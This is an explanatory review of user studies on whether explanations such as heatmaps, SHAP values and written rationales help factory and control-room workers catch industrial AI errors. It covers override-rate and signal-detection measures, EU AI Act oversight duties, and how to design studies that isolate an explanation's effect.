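# Do explanations help people oversee industrial AI? Evidence from user studies in factories, process plants and control rooms

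## Human oversight of industrial AI and what explanations are meant to add

Human oversight of industrial AI means checking an AI system's output in a factory, process plant or control room, and stepping in when it is wrong. Quality inspection in an electronics factory is a simple example. A worker sees a photograph of a finished product beside a reference photograph of a faultless one. An AI system has already scored the product from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The worker then approves or rejects the product. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes this job at a Siemens factory, where the defects include missing, wrong and faulty components.

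Suppose the score is 20 and the product looks fine. Either the worker has overlooked a defect or the AI is wrong, perhaps because of dust or a change in the lighting, and the score doesn't help the worker tell which. Developers therefore often add an explanation, which is information shown with the output to indicate what the output is based on. Here it could be a heatmap, which colours the parts of the photograph that most influenced the score. The worker can then check whether a component is missing in the coloured area.

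It seems natural that explanations would help people catch the AI's errors, but experiments are needed to test this. That question is narrower than whether people work faster with explanations, score higher overall or like the system more.

### Following and overruling

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes oversight as effective when people can detect wrong outputs and malfunctions and intervene appropriately. In a pass-or-reject task, the AI is either right or wrong and the person either follows or overrules it, so each decision has four possible outcomes.

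| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct decision | Overreliance: the error goes through |
| **The person overrules it** | Needless overruling: the person introduces an error | The person catches the error |

An AI error in inspection is either a miss (a faulty item that the AI did not flag) or a false alarm (a sound item that it flagged). Papers sometimes use the same terms for human mistakes, which is confusing. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) uses them only for the AI. It calls a person's mistake an omission error when they overlook a fault and a commission error when they report one that is not there.

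*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the usual definition of overreliance, which includes accepting an incorrect AI output. A worker who accepts an incorrect output ships a defective product if the AI missed the defect, or scraps a good one if it raised a false alarm. Overruling a correct output can lead to the same two results. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who kept searching for themselves often contradicted correct verdicts, and their performance suffered badly.

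The right-hand column of the table is the one that matters for catching errors. The correct override rate, which is the share of AI errors that the person overrules, measures this directly. Overall accuracy can hide a low override rate. For example, someone who accepts every output from an AI that is right 95 percent of the time will score 95 percent without catching any errors.

The table also fits tasks with only two possible answers better than it fits fault diagnosis. With two answers, a person who overrules a wrong output necessarily chooses the right one. In fault diagnosis, an operator may correctly reject the AI's diagnosis of a blocked valve but then wrongly conclude that a pump has failed.

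Oversight also takes more than knowing that an output is wrong. Faas and colleagues draw on four conditions for an effective overseer from Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over one's own conduct (which a badly fatigued person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Explanations bear mainly on the knowledge condition, so an inspector who has an excellent heatmap but no authority to stop the line is still a weak safeguard.

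### Kinds of explanation

Common explanations for images are heatmaps and bounding boxes. In the simulated chocolate factory of Müller and colleagues, participants saw the AI's verdict on whether a mould contained a faulty bar, and a box on the image showing where the fault supposedly was. In a real system, such highlights usually come from a second algorithm that analyses the image classifier from outside, and different algorithms can produce very different highlights for the same classifier. The explanation can therefore be wrong even when the AI is right, for example when the AI correctly calls a mould faulty but the box marks a sound bar. The four-way table has no separate category for these misplaced highlights because it covers only the verdict.

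Sensor data call for something else, because there is often no picture to colour in. The usual choice is feature importance, which gives each input a number for its influence on the output. A widespread method is SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. SHAP splits one output into a baseline and a contribution from each input:

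output = baseline + contribution of input 1 + … + contribution of input *n*

SHAP splits the difference between a model's output and its average output among the inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much the output changes when a given input is added, and averages that change over all possible orders. In practice, software approximates this average. Suppose a controller recommends running a compressor at 75 percent, and its average recommendation is 60. SHAP might attribute +12 points to low network pressure, +5 to a forecast of high demand and −2 to everything else.

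*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to an industrial compressed-air system at several levels. Averages over many situations show which inputs matter in general, scatter plots show how an input's influence changes with its value, and "waterfall" charts break down single decisions. An engineer validating the controller could use all three, while an operator deciding whether to accept a single recommendation mostly needs the waterfall chart.

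Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, a survey of research on factory work, argue that data scientists can interpret SHAP values but that people on the factory floor can rarely act on them. They would rather give a worker an instruction, such as lowering a bench to a stated height, than explain that some variable drives fatigue. This is sensible if the aim is action, but it is less clearly an improvement for catching errors, because an instruction without reasons gives the worker less to check.

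A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the AI to classify a case differently. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) traces the method to Wachter and colleagues, who in 2017 framed it as the optimisation problem of finding the input closest to the actual one that the model puts in a different class. For a pump classified as damaged, the explanation might be that the AI would have classified it as healthy if the vibration had been a third lower. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* notes that counterfactuals are harder to use for deciding which component to replace, because changes in many different components could each change the classification, and a list of all of them is not much use to a technician. A counterfactual also describes the model's behaviour, so damping the vibration may change the classification without repairing the pump.

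The last kind is the written rationale, which large language models have made much easier to produce. In *S2S-FDD*, Li and Zhao (2026) first turn raw sensor signals into sentences about trends, periodic patterns and deviations. A language model then follows a tree of diagnostic steps, using past maintenance documents and requesting further signals. The aim is to explain why a fault occurred and how to repair it, whereas older systems give only an anomaly score or a fault category. Li and Zhao tried the method on a multiphase flow process and found it feasible.

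Written rationales can also be generated from the output of another explanation method. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) converts SHAP values into text about why an optimiser recommends particular settings for high-pressure grinding rolls, machines that crush ore. In informal feedback, two process engineers and a specialist in these machines found the texts helpful and accurate. A proper user study is still to come, and the experts' approval does not show whether they would have noticed a bad recommendation.

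### Checking the AI or being persuaded by it

The case for explanations rests on the hypothesis, stated by Senoner and colleagues, that experts compare an explanation with their own knowledge of the domain, follow the AI when its reasons hold up, and overrule it when they do not. The explanation is meant to help people use their knowledge in the decision, which a score alone tends to prevent, but it does not make the AI more accurate. In Senoner and colleagues' experiment, factory workers who saw heatmaps inspected more accurately than workers who saw only the score.

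For this to work, the explanation has to reflect what drove the output, it has to look wrong when the output is wrong, and the person has to know enough to notice. False alarms fit the hypothesis well because the heatmap shows the inspector where to look, and the inspector can see that the solder joint there is fine. Misses, which are often more dangerous, fit it poorly because, as Müller and colleagues note, the explanation will probably highlight nothing when the AI has overlooked a fault. A heatmap might still faintly mark a defect that the AI underrated, but otherwise the inspector gets an unmarked image with no indication of where to check.

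The rival hypothesis is that explanations change people's behaviour without improving their judgement, and it comes in two versions.

An explanation makes an AI output more persuasive, whether or not the output is right. The clearest evidence for this comes from outside industry. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw AI predictions with explanations that a language model had written to be more or less persuasive. Their average accuracy did not meaningfully improve. They relied on the AI more, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. They also took longer to decide, so they were not simply relying on the AI to save time.

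In the other version, a highlight draws the eye to one place, and the person searches the rest of the image less. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling, and Müller and colleagues trace it through three decades of research on visual cues. In mammography, marks on healthy tissue led readers to declare patients free of cancer when the cancer was elsewhere in the image. Another radiology study compared full circles around suspicious areas with weaker markings, and found that the circles made people better at finding tumours inside them but worse at finding those outside. In this research, the most helpful cues tend to be the most harmful when they are wrong, because people trust reliable cues more and depend on cues more when the task is difficult.

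The checking and persuasion hypotheses both predict that people with explanations will follow correct AI outputs more often. When the AI is wrong, checking should raise the correct override rate, while persuasion should lower it. However, checking can itself cause errors when an explanation highlights the wrong area. An inspector may look at the marked area, correctly find nothing wrong there, conclude that the AI has raised a false alarm and pass a faulty item.

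Each account could well be true for some people, tasks and displays, so it makes sense to test explanations on the people who will use them. Müller and colleagues found that most human-centred evaluations had instead relied on subjective ratings and used general images, such as pictures of cats and dogs.

### Practical stakes and the legal duty

A plant that has a person oversee an AI system usually wants both less work and a safeguard, but these goals conflict. An inspector who redoes the whole inspection saves little labour, while one who accepts whatever the AI produces provides no safeguard. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, domain experts overseeing an AI that graded student tests often resorted to checking every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Explanations are meant to let people check the AI's output quickly, without redoing all its work. A company that expects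 them to do so may drop other protections, such as a second inspection, so it matters a good deal whether they work.

Human oversight is also becoming a legal requirement in the European Union. Article 14 of the AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee systems the Act classifies as high-risk while those systems are in use. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system, must supply it in a form that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

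Article 14 of the AI Act mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, and does not require explanations. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on providers, arguing that it does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

The oversight duty in Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI, so it does not cover all industrial systems. The European Commission describes two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a product under listed EU product laws, or is itself such a product. The second covers a list of sensitive uses, including safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Parliament and Council's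 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the first route. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An inspection system that looks for scratches on casings, for example, therefore falls outside Article 14.

Machinery is now handled separately. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In civil aviation, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under aviation law.

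For infrastructure, similar AI systems can fall on either side of the high-risk boundary. Draft guidance on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies AI pressure sensors in water systems as high-risk, along with anomaly detection that supports critical decisions about grid stability or shutdown. It excludes predictive maintenance for gas pipelines, image checks of newly installed electricity meters, and a system that warns a grid control centre of likely outages as one precaution among several. In that last case, the operator decides how to respond to the AI's warning, so overreliance can still arise. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, adds that a system is high-risk only if the company using it is formally a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

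The high-risk rules, including Article 14, are not yet binding because the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

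## Measuring whether people catch the AI's errors

Studies can test an explanation by comparing how often people decide correctly with and without it. This comparison is useful, but it can't show whether people catch more of the AI's errors, because accuracy can also rise when they overrule fewer of its correct outputs.

### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

Suppose an inspector can't tell the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones, and overrules some of them at random. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that the inspector's expected accuracy is then:

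accuracy = share followed × AI accuracy + share overruled × (1 − AI accuracy)

If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the inspector overrules 20 percent of its outputs at random, accuracy is 74 percent. If an explanation leads the inspector to overrule only 5 percent, still at random, accuracy rises to 86 percent, but the share of AI errors caught drops from 20 percent to 5 percent. Overruling less often has both effects whenever the AI is right more than half the time, which is presumably true of every system a plant would install.

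Schoeffer and colleagues also give a hypothetical case in which two explanations improve accuracy equally. The AI is right 70 percent of the time, and without explanations people follow half of its outputs at random, so they are right half the time. With one explanation, they overrule every wrong output but also many right ones, and their accuracy rises to 60 percent. With the other, they follow 90 percent of the outputs and catch no errors, yet their accuracy also rises to 60 percent.

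Scoring higher than the AI alone is better evidence that a person catches its errors, because someone who overrules it at random can't do that on average. In a short test, they can still do it by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues put the chance at about 18 percent when the AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and the person follows 7 outputs picked at random and overrules the other 3.

### Formulas for detection and overruling

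Some measures compare people's decisions with the true state of the items, while override rates look at what people did with the AI's outputs.

| Measure | Formula | Result for someone who accepts every output |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection rate | faulty items rejected ÷ all faulty items | Same as the AI's |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × (sound items passed ÷ all sound items + faulty items rejected ÷ all faulty items) | Same as the AI's |
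| Correct override rate | wrong AI outputs overruled ÷ all wrong AI outputs | 0 |
| Wrong override rate | correct AI outputs overruled ÷ all correct AI outputs | 0 |

Overall accuracy in a pass-or-reject task depends on both override rates:

accuracy = AI accuracy × (1 − wrong override rate) + (1 − AI accuracy) × correct override rate

When an AI is right 95 percent of the time, the wrong override rate affects overall accuracy 19 times as much as the correct override rate does. An explanation that lowers the wrong override rate by one percentage point could also lower the correct override rate by 18 points and still improve accuracy.

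Balanced accuracy is useful because faults are usually rare. If 5 percent of items are faulty, an inspector who passes everything has an accuracy of 95 percent but a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent. Senoner and colleagues used balanced accuracy and the defect detection rate in their Siemens experiment, and both are sensible measures of inspection quality. Neither isolates error catching, however, as the defect detection rate shows when it is split into its parts:

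defect detection rate = share of faults the AI flags × share of those flags the person accepts + share of faults the AI misses × share of those misses the person catches

Suppose the AI flags 80 percent of faulty items. Without a heatmap, inspectors accept 90 percent of these correct flags and catch 30 percent of the faulty items the AI misses, so they reject 78 percent of all faulty items. With a heatmap, they accept 98 percent of the correct flags and catch 15 percent of the misses, so they reject 81 percent. The factory ships fewer defects, even though its inspectors catch half as many of the AI's misses. This benefit depends on the AI continuing to perform well. If a change in lighting cut the AI's detection rate to 60 percent and inspectors accepted flags and caught misses at the same rates as before, they would reject 65 percent of faulty items with the heatmap and 66 percent without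 it.

The correct override rate can also mislead, because it combines misses with false alarms. Suppose the AI misses 20 defects in a batch and raises 45 false alarms. An inspector who clears every false alarm but finds none of the missed defects has a correct override rate of 69 percent (45 of 65 errors). Explanations probably help more with false alarms than with misses, so a study should report the rate separately for each.

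Some studies ask people to decide alone before seeing the AI's output, which allows a stricter definition of overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the term only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. The stricter and looser definitions can give very different numbers for the same data. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meal planning for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The suggestion was wrong in 486 cases. People had started with the right answer in 203 of these cases, and they kept it in 109 of those 203, or 54 percent. Across all 486 cases, they ended with the right answer in only 128, or 26 percent, because most of those who started out wrong stayed wrong.

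The 54 percent figure better reflects the AI's influence, while the 26 percent figure is closer to what an organisation would experience. The stricter definition also excludes cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's, because it is impossible to tell whether they relied on the AI.

Where the AI's output is a number, such as a compressor setting, following it is a matter of degree. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a standard measure from research on advice:

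weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |AI's answer − first answer|

If an operator would have chosen 60 percent, sees a recommendation of 75 and settles on 70, the weight of advice is 0.67. Operators who catch errors should give less weight to bad recommendations than to good ones, so an average over all cases is not very informative.

### Separating discrimination from willingness to overrule

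An inspector with a high correct override rate may be good at spotting errors or may simply overrule a lot. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. It assumes that every AI output arouses some degree of suspicion in the person, and that wrong outputs arouse more on average. The person overrules whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, the distance between the two curves is:

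d' = z(correct override rate) − z(wrong override rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means that people overrule wrong outputs no more often than right ones. The threshold has its own formula:

c = −½ × [z(correct override rate) + z(wrong override rate)]

A higher c means that people are more reluctant to overrule the AI. For example, an inspector who overrules 50 percent of wrong outputs and 16 percent of right ones has a d' of about 1 and a c of about 0.5. A colleague who overrules 84 percent of wrong outputs and 50 percent of right ones has the same d' but a c of about −0.5. They are equally good at telling the AI's errors from its correct outputs, but the colleague has a lower threshold for overruling it.

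An explanation that helps people check the AI should raise d', their ability to tell its errors from its correct outputs. If it only changes c, their threshold for rejecting an output, a plant could probably get much the same effect by telling inspectors to be more or less critical. The threshold still matters, because the best one depends on how often the AI is wrong and on how much a shipped defect costs compared with a scrapped good part.

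Similar accuracy can also hide a difference in how much evidence people require before deciding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared ways of presenting AI support and found similar overall accuracy, but people who received recommendations required less evidence. Domain expertise did not prevent this.

Some papers set up the calculation differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a "hit" as following correct advice and a "false alarm" as following incorrect advice. This leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative c in that paper means that people follow advice often.

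If each participant sees only four AI errors, some will catch none or all of them, and z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors before dividing. With four errors, catching none then counts as 10 percent and catching all counts as 90 percent. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction when measuring how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones. The correction keeps z finite, but four errors still provide very little information about any one person.

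### The used-car experiment

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually complete set of numbers. The study used multi-modal AI, which combines several kinds of input, in this case photographs and technical specifications. The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but were not professional dealers or appraisers. Each participant judged whether the asking price in each of 16 online listings was reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had decided the right answers beforehand.

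The AI's verdicts came from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. For each car, the researchers queried it once with the photographs, once with the specifications, and once with both. They then chose listings so that the combined verdict was right 75 percent of the time, and every participant saw 12 right verdicts and 4 wrong ones. Participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right.

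There were four groups of 60 people. The first group saw only the combined verdict, and the second also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. The third saw the combined verdict with a short written explanation, and the fourth saw all three verdicts with an explanation for each. The table shows the results, with d' and c calculated from the published rates.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Correct override rate | Wrong override rate | d' | c |
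|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 61.8% | 43.8% | 32.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 36.4% | 27.9% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| With an explanation | 63.9% | 40.0% | 28.1% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 35.4% | 22.6% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher with the richest interface than with the plainest. People followed correct advice more often (77.4 percent of the time, up from 67.8 percent) but overruled wrong advice less often. The gain outweighed the loss because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. People's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice (d') barely changed. If we treat every decision as independent, the standard error of the change in d' is about 0.14, twice the size of the change. The change in people's willingness to overrule the AI (c) is almost four times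 its standard error. So people mostly became less willing to overrule the AI, and there is no good evidence that they became better at telling when it was wrong.

Mishra and colleagues found a clear difference between the four groups when the AI was right (p = .0008), but no reliable difference when it was wrong (p = .218). These results are not enough to conclude that the richest interface made people worse at catching errors. Each group faced only 240 wrong verdicts, against 720 right ones. Studies usually have the least data on the cases that matter most for oversight.

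The richest interface combined explanations with separate verdicts, so comparing it with the plainest one doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. On average across both ways of showing the verdicts, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The correct override rate fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, which could easily be chance. Showing separate verdicts lowered that rate more, from 41.9 to 35.8 percent (p = .040).

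That damage came entirely from cases in which the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict. When participants could see this agreement, they overruled 25.0 percent of wrong verdicts, compared with 37.5 percent when they couldn't. Yet agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right, since its accuracy was 75 percent by design whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing the disagreement made almost no difference.

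The paper's figures for the four outcomes are easy to misread because they are percentages of all decisions. With the plainest interface, people caught 43.8 percent of the errors, but correct overrides appear as 10.9 percent. The term "appropriate reliance" is also easy to misread. The paper uses it to mean that the final decision was correct, which in this task is the same as accuracy, so an explanation can "improve appropriate reliance" even if people catch fewer errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, requiring that people be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

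All four groups would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have given them 75 percent accuracy. Professionals such as factory inspectors might get more out of the same explanations than these used-car buyers did, since participants who said they knew more about judging car prices overruled wrong verdicts more often.

### Ratings of trust, understanding and satisfaction

Many studies of explanations ask people how they feel about the system and don't measure their decisions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) is a careful recent example. The study tested whether a text written by a language model makes heatmaps and charts easier to understand. Its 128 online participants went through seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attack risk and the inspection of a circuit board. They saw each heatmap or chart once alone and once with a text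 by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. After each viewing, they rated two statements on a five-point scale, one about understanding how the predictive model works and one about trusting its prediction.

With the text, average understanding rose by 0.35 points (from 3.61 to 3.96) and trust by 0.26 points (from 3.76 to 4.01). Understanding rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points. The results were similar among the 75 participants who passed all the attention checks, and in an earlier study of 63 people that used texts from an older model. People seem to like having the text and feel that they understand more.

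The study doesn't show whether participants would catch more errors. They never had to accept or overrule an output, so there is no override rate. The study also didn't test whether their understanding was correct. Higher trust is an improvement only if the prediction is right. A text that raised trust in every prediction by the same amount would score well in this study but could make oversight worse.

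The circuit-board text may have raised trust because it mentioned that heatmaps had improved inspectors' accuracy in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues. That result is a good reason to think well of heatmaps in general, but it isn't evidence about whether the verdict on this particular board is right.

Truss and colleagues also found that people whose understanding rose more tended to gain more trust, and that increased understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. They acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand, or may only have sounded logical enough to make them think they understood. For high-stakes uses, they recommend comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of actual reliance, which seems right.

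Even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't measure reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that trust is an attitude, reliance is a behavior, and either can occur without the other. An operator who distrusts the AI may still follow it when ten alarms need a response.

Ratings can also conflict with each other. When Chen and colleagues gave people written explanations, ratings of the system's reliability rose from 4.72 to 5.56, but ratings of its complexity also rose, from 5.11 to 5.78. Trust fell slightly, but that group had only 18 people, so the fall could be due to chance. A study that reported only one of these ratings could make the explanation look like a success or a failure, depending on which one it reported.

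Direct evidence shows that ratings can favour the worse explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75 percent of the time, gave a recommendation with one of two explanations. One showed four meals that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

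The 65 people who saw both explanations trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), and 63 percent preferred them. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63 percent of the time with the similar meals and 48 percent with the lists. When it was right, they answered correctly 78 percent of the time with the similar meals and 81 percent with the lists. These rates give a d' of about 1.10 for the similar meals and 0.83 for the lists, so the explanation that people liked less seems to have helped them more in telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Overall accuracy, which didn't differ significantly between the two, would also have failed to show this.

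A likely reason is that mistakes were easier to see in pictures. In one case the AI had confused churros and chocolate with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, an error that is fairly obvious when the similar meals shown are all plates of fries. The comparison gives designers good reason not to choose between explanations by asking users which they prefer, though it doesn't show that either explanation is better than none.

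### Predicting the AI's output as a test of understanding

Forward simulation tests understanding more objectively than self-reports do. People see a case, often with an explanation, and predict what the AI will output. If they predict well, they have presumably understood something about how it works.

Buçinca and colleagues also ran this test, with 183 other people and the same meals. Participants predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either explanation, at 64 percent, so the test did not reveal the difference in error catching. Preferences also reversed, with 62 percent now favouring the similar meals. The researchers suggest that predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore it. Asking people to think aloud may have the same effect. When 11 people did the real task while talking through their reasoning, their preferences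 resembled those from the prediction task. Usability studies in which an operator talks a researcher through the screen may therefore be misleading.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people can be better at predicting a model's output but worse at catching its errors. In their first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a statistical model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. The model used either two or all eight of an apartment's features, but both versions made practically identical predictions. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

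People who saw the formula with two features were the best at guessing the model's predictions. The last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, tested whether people would catch an error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for this unusual combination, so its prediction was far too high. People who had seen the formula gave price estimates closer to this prediction than people who hadn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices produced the same result.

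Later experiments suggest that people who saw the formula were probably too occupied with it to notice the bathrooms. The difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and people who saw the formula also did better when they had estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. The finding rests on very few apartments, and the one with three bathrooms was invented. Still, it shows that people can know how a model works and miss a case it handles badly. An operator could predict a diagnostic system's output perfectly and overlook a loose sensor. For oversight, it would be more relevant to ask people when the AI is likely to be wrong.

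### Decision time and workload

Decision time matters to a plant but is hard to interpret on its own. People may decide faster because the explanation lets them verify the output quickly or because they have stopped checking, and more slowly because they are examining the case or because the display confuses them. In the study of persuasive explanations by language models, people took longer and still relied more on wrong predictions. Truss and colleagues found that people spent about 5 percent longer on a page with the added text, but the difference was not reliable. Nobody was making a decision on those pages, so the result provides little evidence about inspection speed.

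Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire, most often the NASA Task Load Index or a version of it, which asks about mental demand, effort and frustration, among other things. Low workload, like speed, can be a good or a bad sign, because people may report it after skipping an explanation that was too demanding to use. In the prediction task of Buçinca and colleagues, people rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding than the similar meals (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5). The researchers suspect that people in the real task avoided this effort by accepting the AI's recommendation, which would explain why they caught fewer errors with the lists.

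The time people spend on outputs is much more informative when a study reports it separately for right and wrong outputs, alongside override rates. If an explanation helps people check the AI, they should get through the right outputs quickly and spend the time they save on the wrong ones. If they speed up equally on both and override fewer of the wrong ones, they are probably checking less.

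## Designing a study that isolates the effect of an explanation

Workers who are shown heatmaps may catch 90 percent of an AI's errors for reasons unrelated to the heatmaps. The workers may be experienced, the errors may be easy to see, or the AI may have been wrong so often that everyone stopped trusting it. Only the study's design can rule out these other causes, and the first decision is how closely the study should resemble the real job.

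### Real tasks, simplified tasks and tests without people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation, and researchers still use its terms. In application-grounded evaluation, people who do the job perform the real task or a part of it. In human-grounded evaluation, people perform a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They can be laypeople, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead compute a score, such as how few inputs an explanation uses, and treat it as a stand-in for the explanation's quality.

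Doshi-Velez and Kim see a use for each level of evaluation. Scores suit methods too immature to try on people and types of explanation that human experiments have already validated. Simplified tasks suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand under severe time pressure. Tests on the real task are the most expensive, but they show directly whether the system does its intended job.

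Automated scores of explanations are weak evidence about whether workers catch errors. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and notes that automated scores typically differ from user study results. Yet Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* that only about 20 percent of evaluations of explanations involve users, and only about 5 percent test real users on real tasks.

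Language models may offer a cheap way to screen explanations before a user study. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 models stand in for the participants of five earlier studies and checked whether they ranked the explanations as people had. In a study where healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a classifier, 12 of the 14 models tended towards the human ranking, but only five did so reliably. A plant could perhaps use such a test to choose which of ten displays to try with its workers, but it would still need to run that trial.

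### Comparison conditions

A full study has four conditions. People work unaided, with the AI's verdict alone, with the verdict and its explanation, or with the verdict and a sham explanation, which looks like a real one but doesn't reflect what drove the verdict.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Unaided or AI without explanation | Does the AI's verdict help people? |
| AI without or with explanation | Does adding the explanation help? |
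| AI with sham or real explanation | Does the content of the explanation matter? |
| Unaided or AI with explanation | Does the whole package help? |

People often argue for explanations by comparing users who have an explained AI with users who have no AI, but this mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the AI's verdict. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise a well-known study of five anaesthetists for this reason. The anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen better with an explained AI than without any AI. This is good evidence that the AI helped, but it doesn't show whether the explanations contributed.

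A study can greatly overstate the effect of an explanation if it doesn't also test the AI without one. When Senoner and colleagues repeated their circuit-board task with online workers, balanced accuracy was 72.4 percent unaided, 81.4 percent with the AI's score, and 87.6 percent with the score and a heatmap. Without the score-only condition, the heatmap would have seemed to add about 15 percentage points instead of about 6.

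The unaided condition is still useful for studying error catching, because it shows which of the AI's errors people could have avoided on their own. Suppose unaided inspectors find 70 percent of the defects that the AI misses, while inspectors who see its verdict find 40 percent. Seeing the verdict has then led inspectors to miss defects they could have found without it. An explanation that raises the figure to 55 percent reverses only half of that drop.

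A sham explanation controls for the effects of simply being shown an explanation. People may try harder when a display looks sophisticated, or when they expect it to help. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants who believed that an AI was supporting them performed better and responded faster, even though the AI was fake and the researchers had told them it would perform poorly. So a warning in the instructions isn't enough to remove the effect of expectations.

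A sham explanation can make people perform worse than no explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used heatmaps that marked visually striking parts of an image, regardless of what the classifier had relied on. People who trained with these heatmaps predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who trained without any explanation. A real explanation can therefore beat a sham just by being less misleading. This is quite likely in inspection, since a random heatmap on a faulty circuit board will usually mark a sound component. A result is convincing only if the real explanation beats both the sham and the AI without explanation.

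Each participant should also see only the real explanation or only the sham. Senoner and colleagues discuss a medical study in which the same participants saw both real and deliberately biased explanations, and the real ones improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Senoner and colleagues suspect that the biased explanations lowered trust in the AI, which could have made the real ones look less useful.

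A study can also compare participants' accuracy with the AI's own, which takes no extra work. Müller found that people with heatmaps usually did no better than the AI alone. When they did better, people with no heatmaps or deliberately uninformative ones sometimes did just as well.

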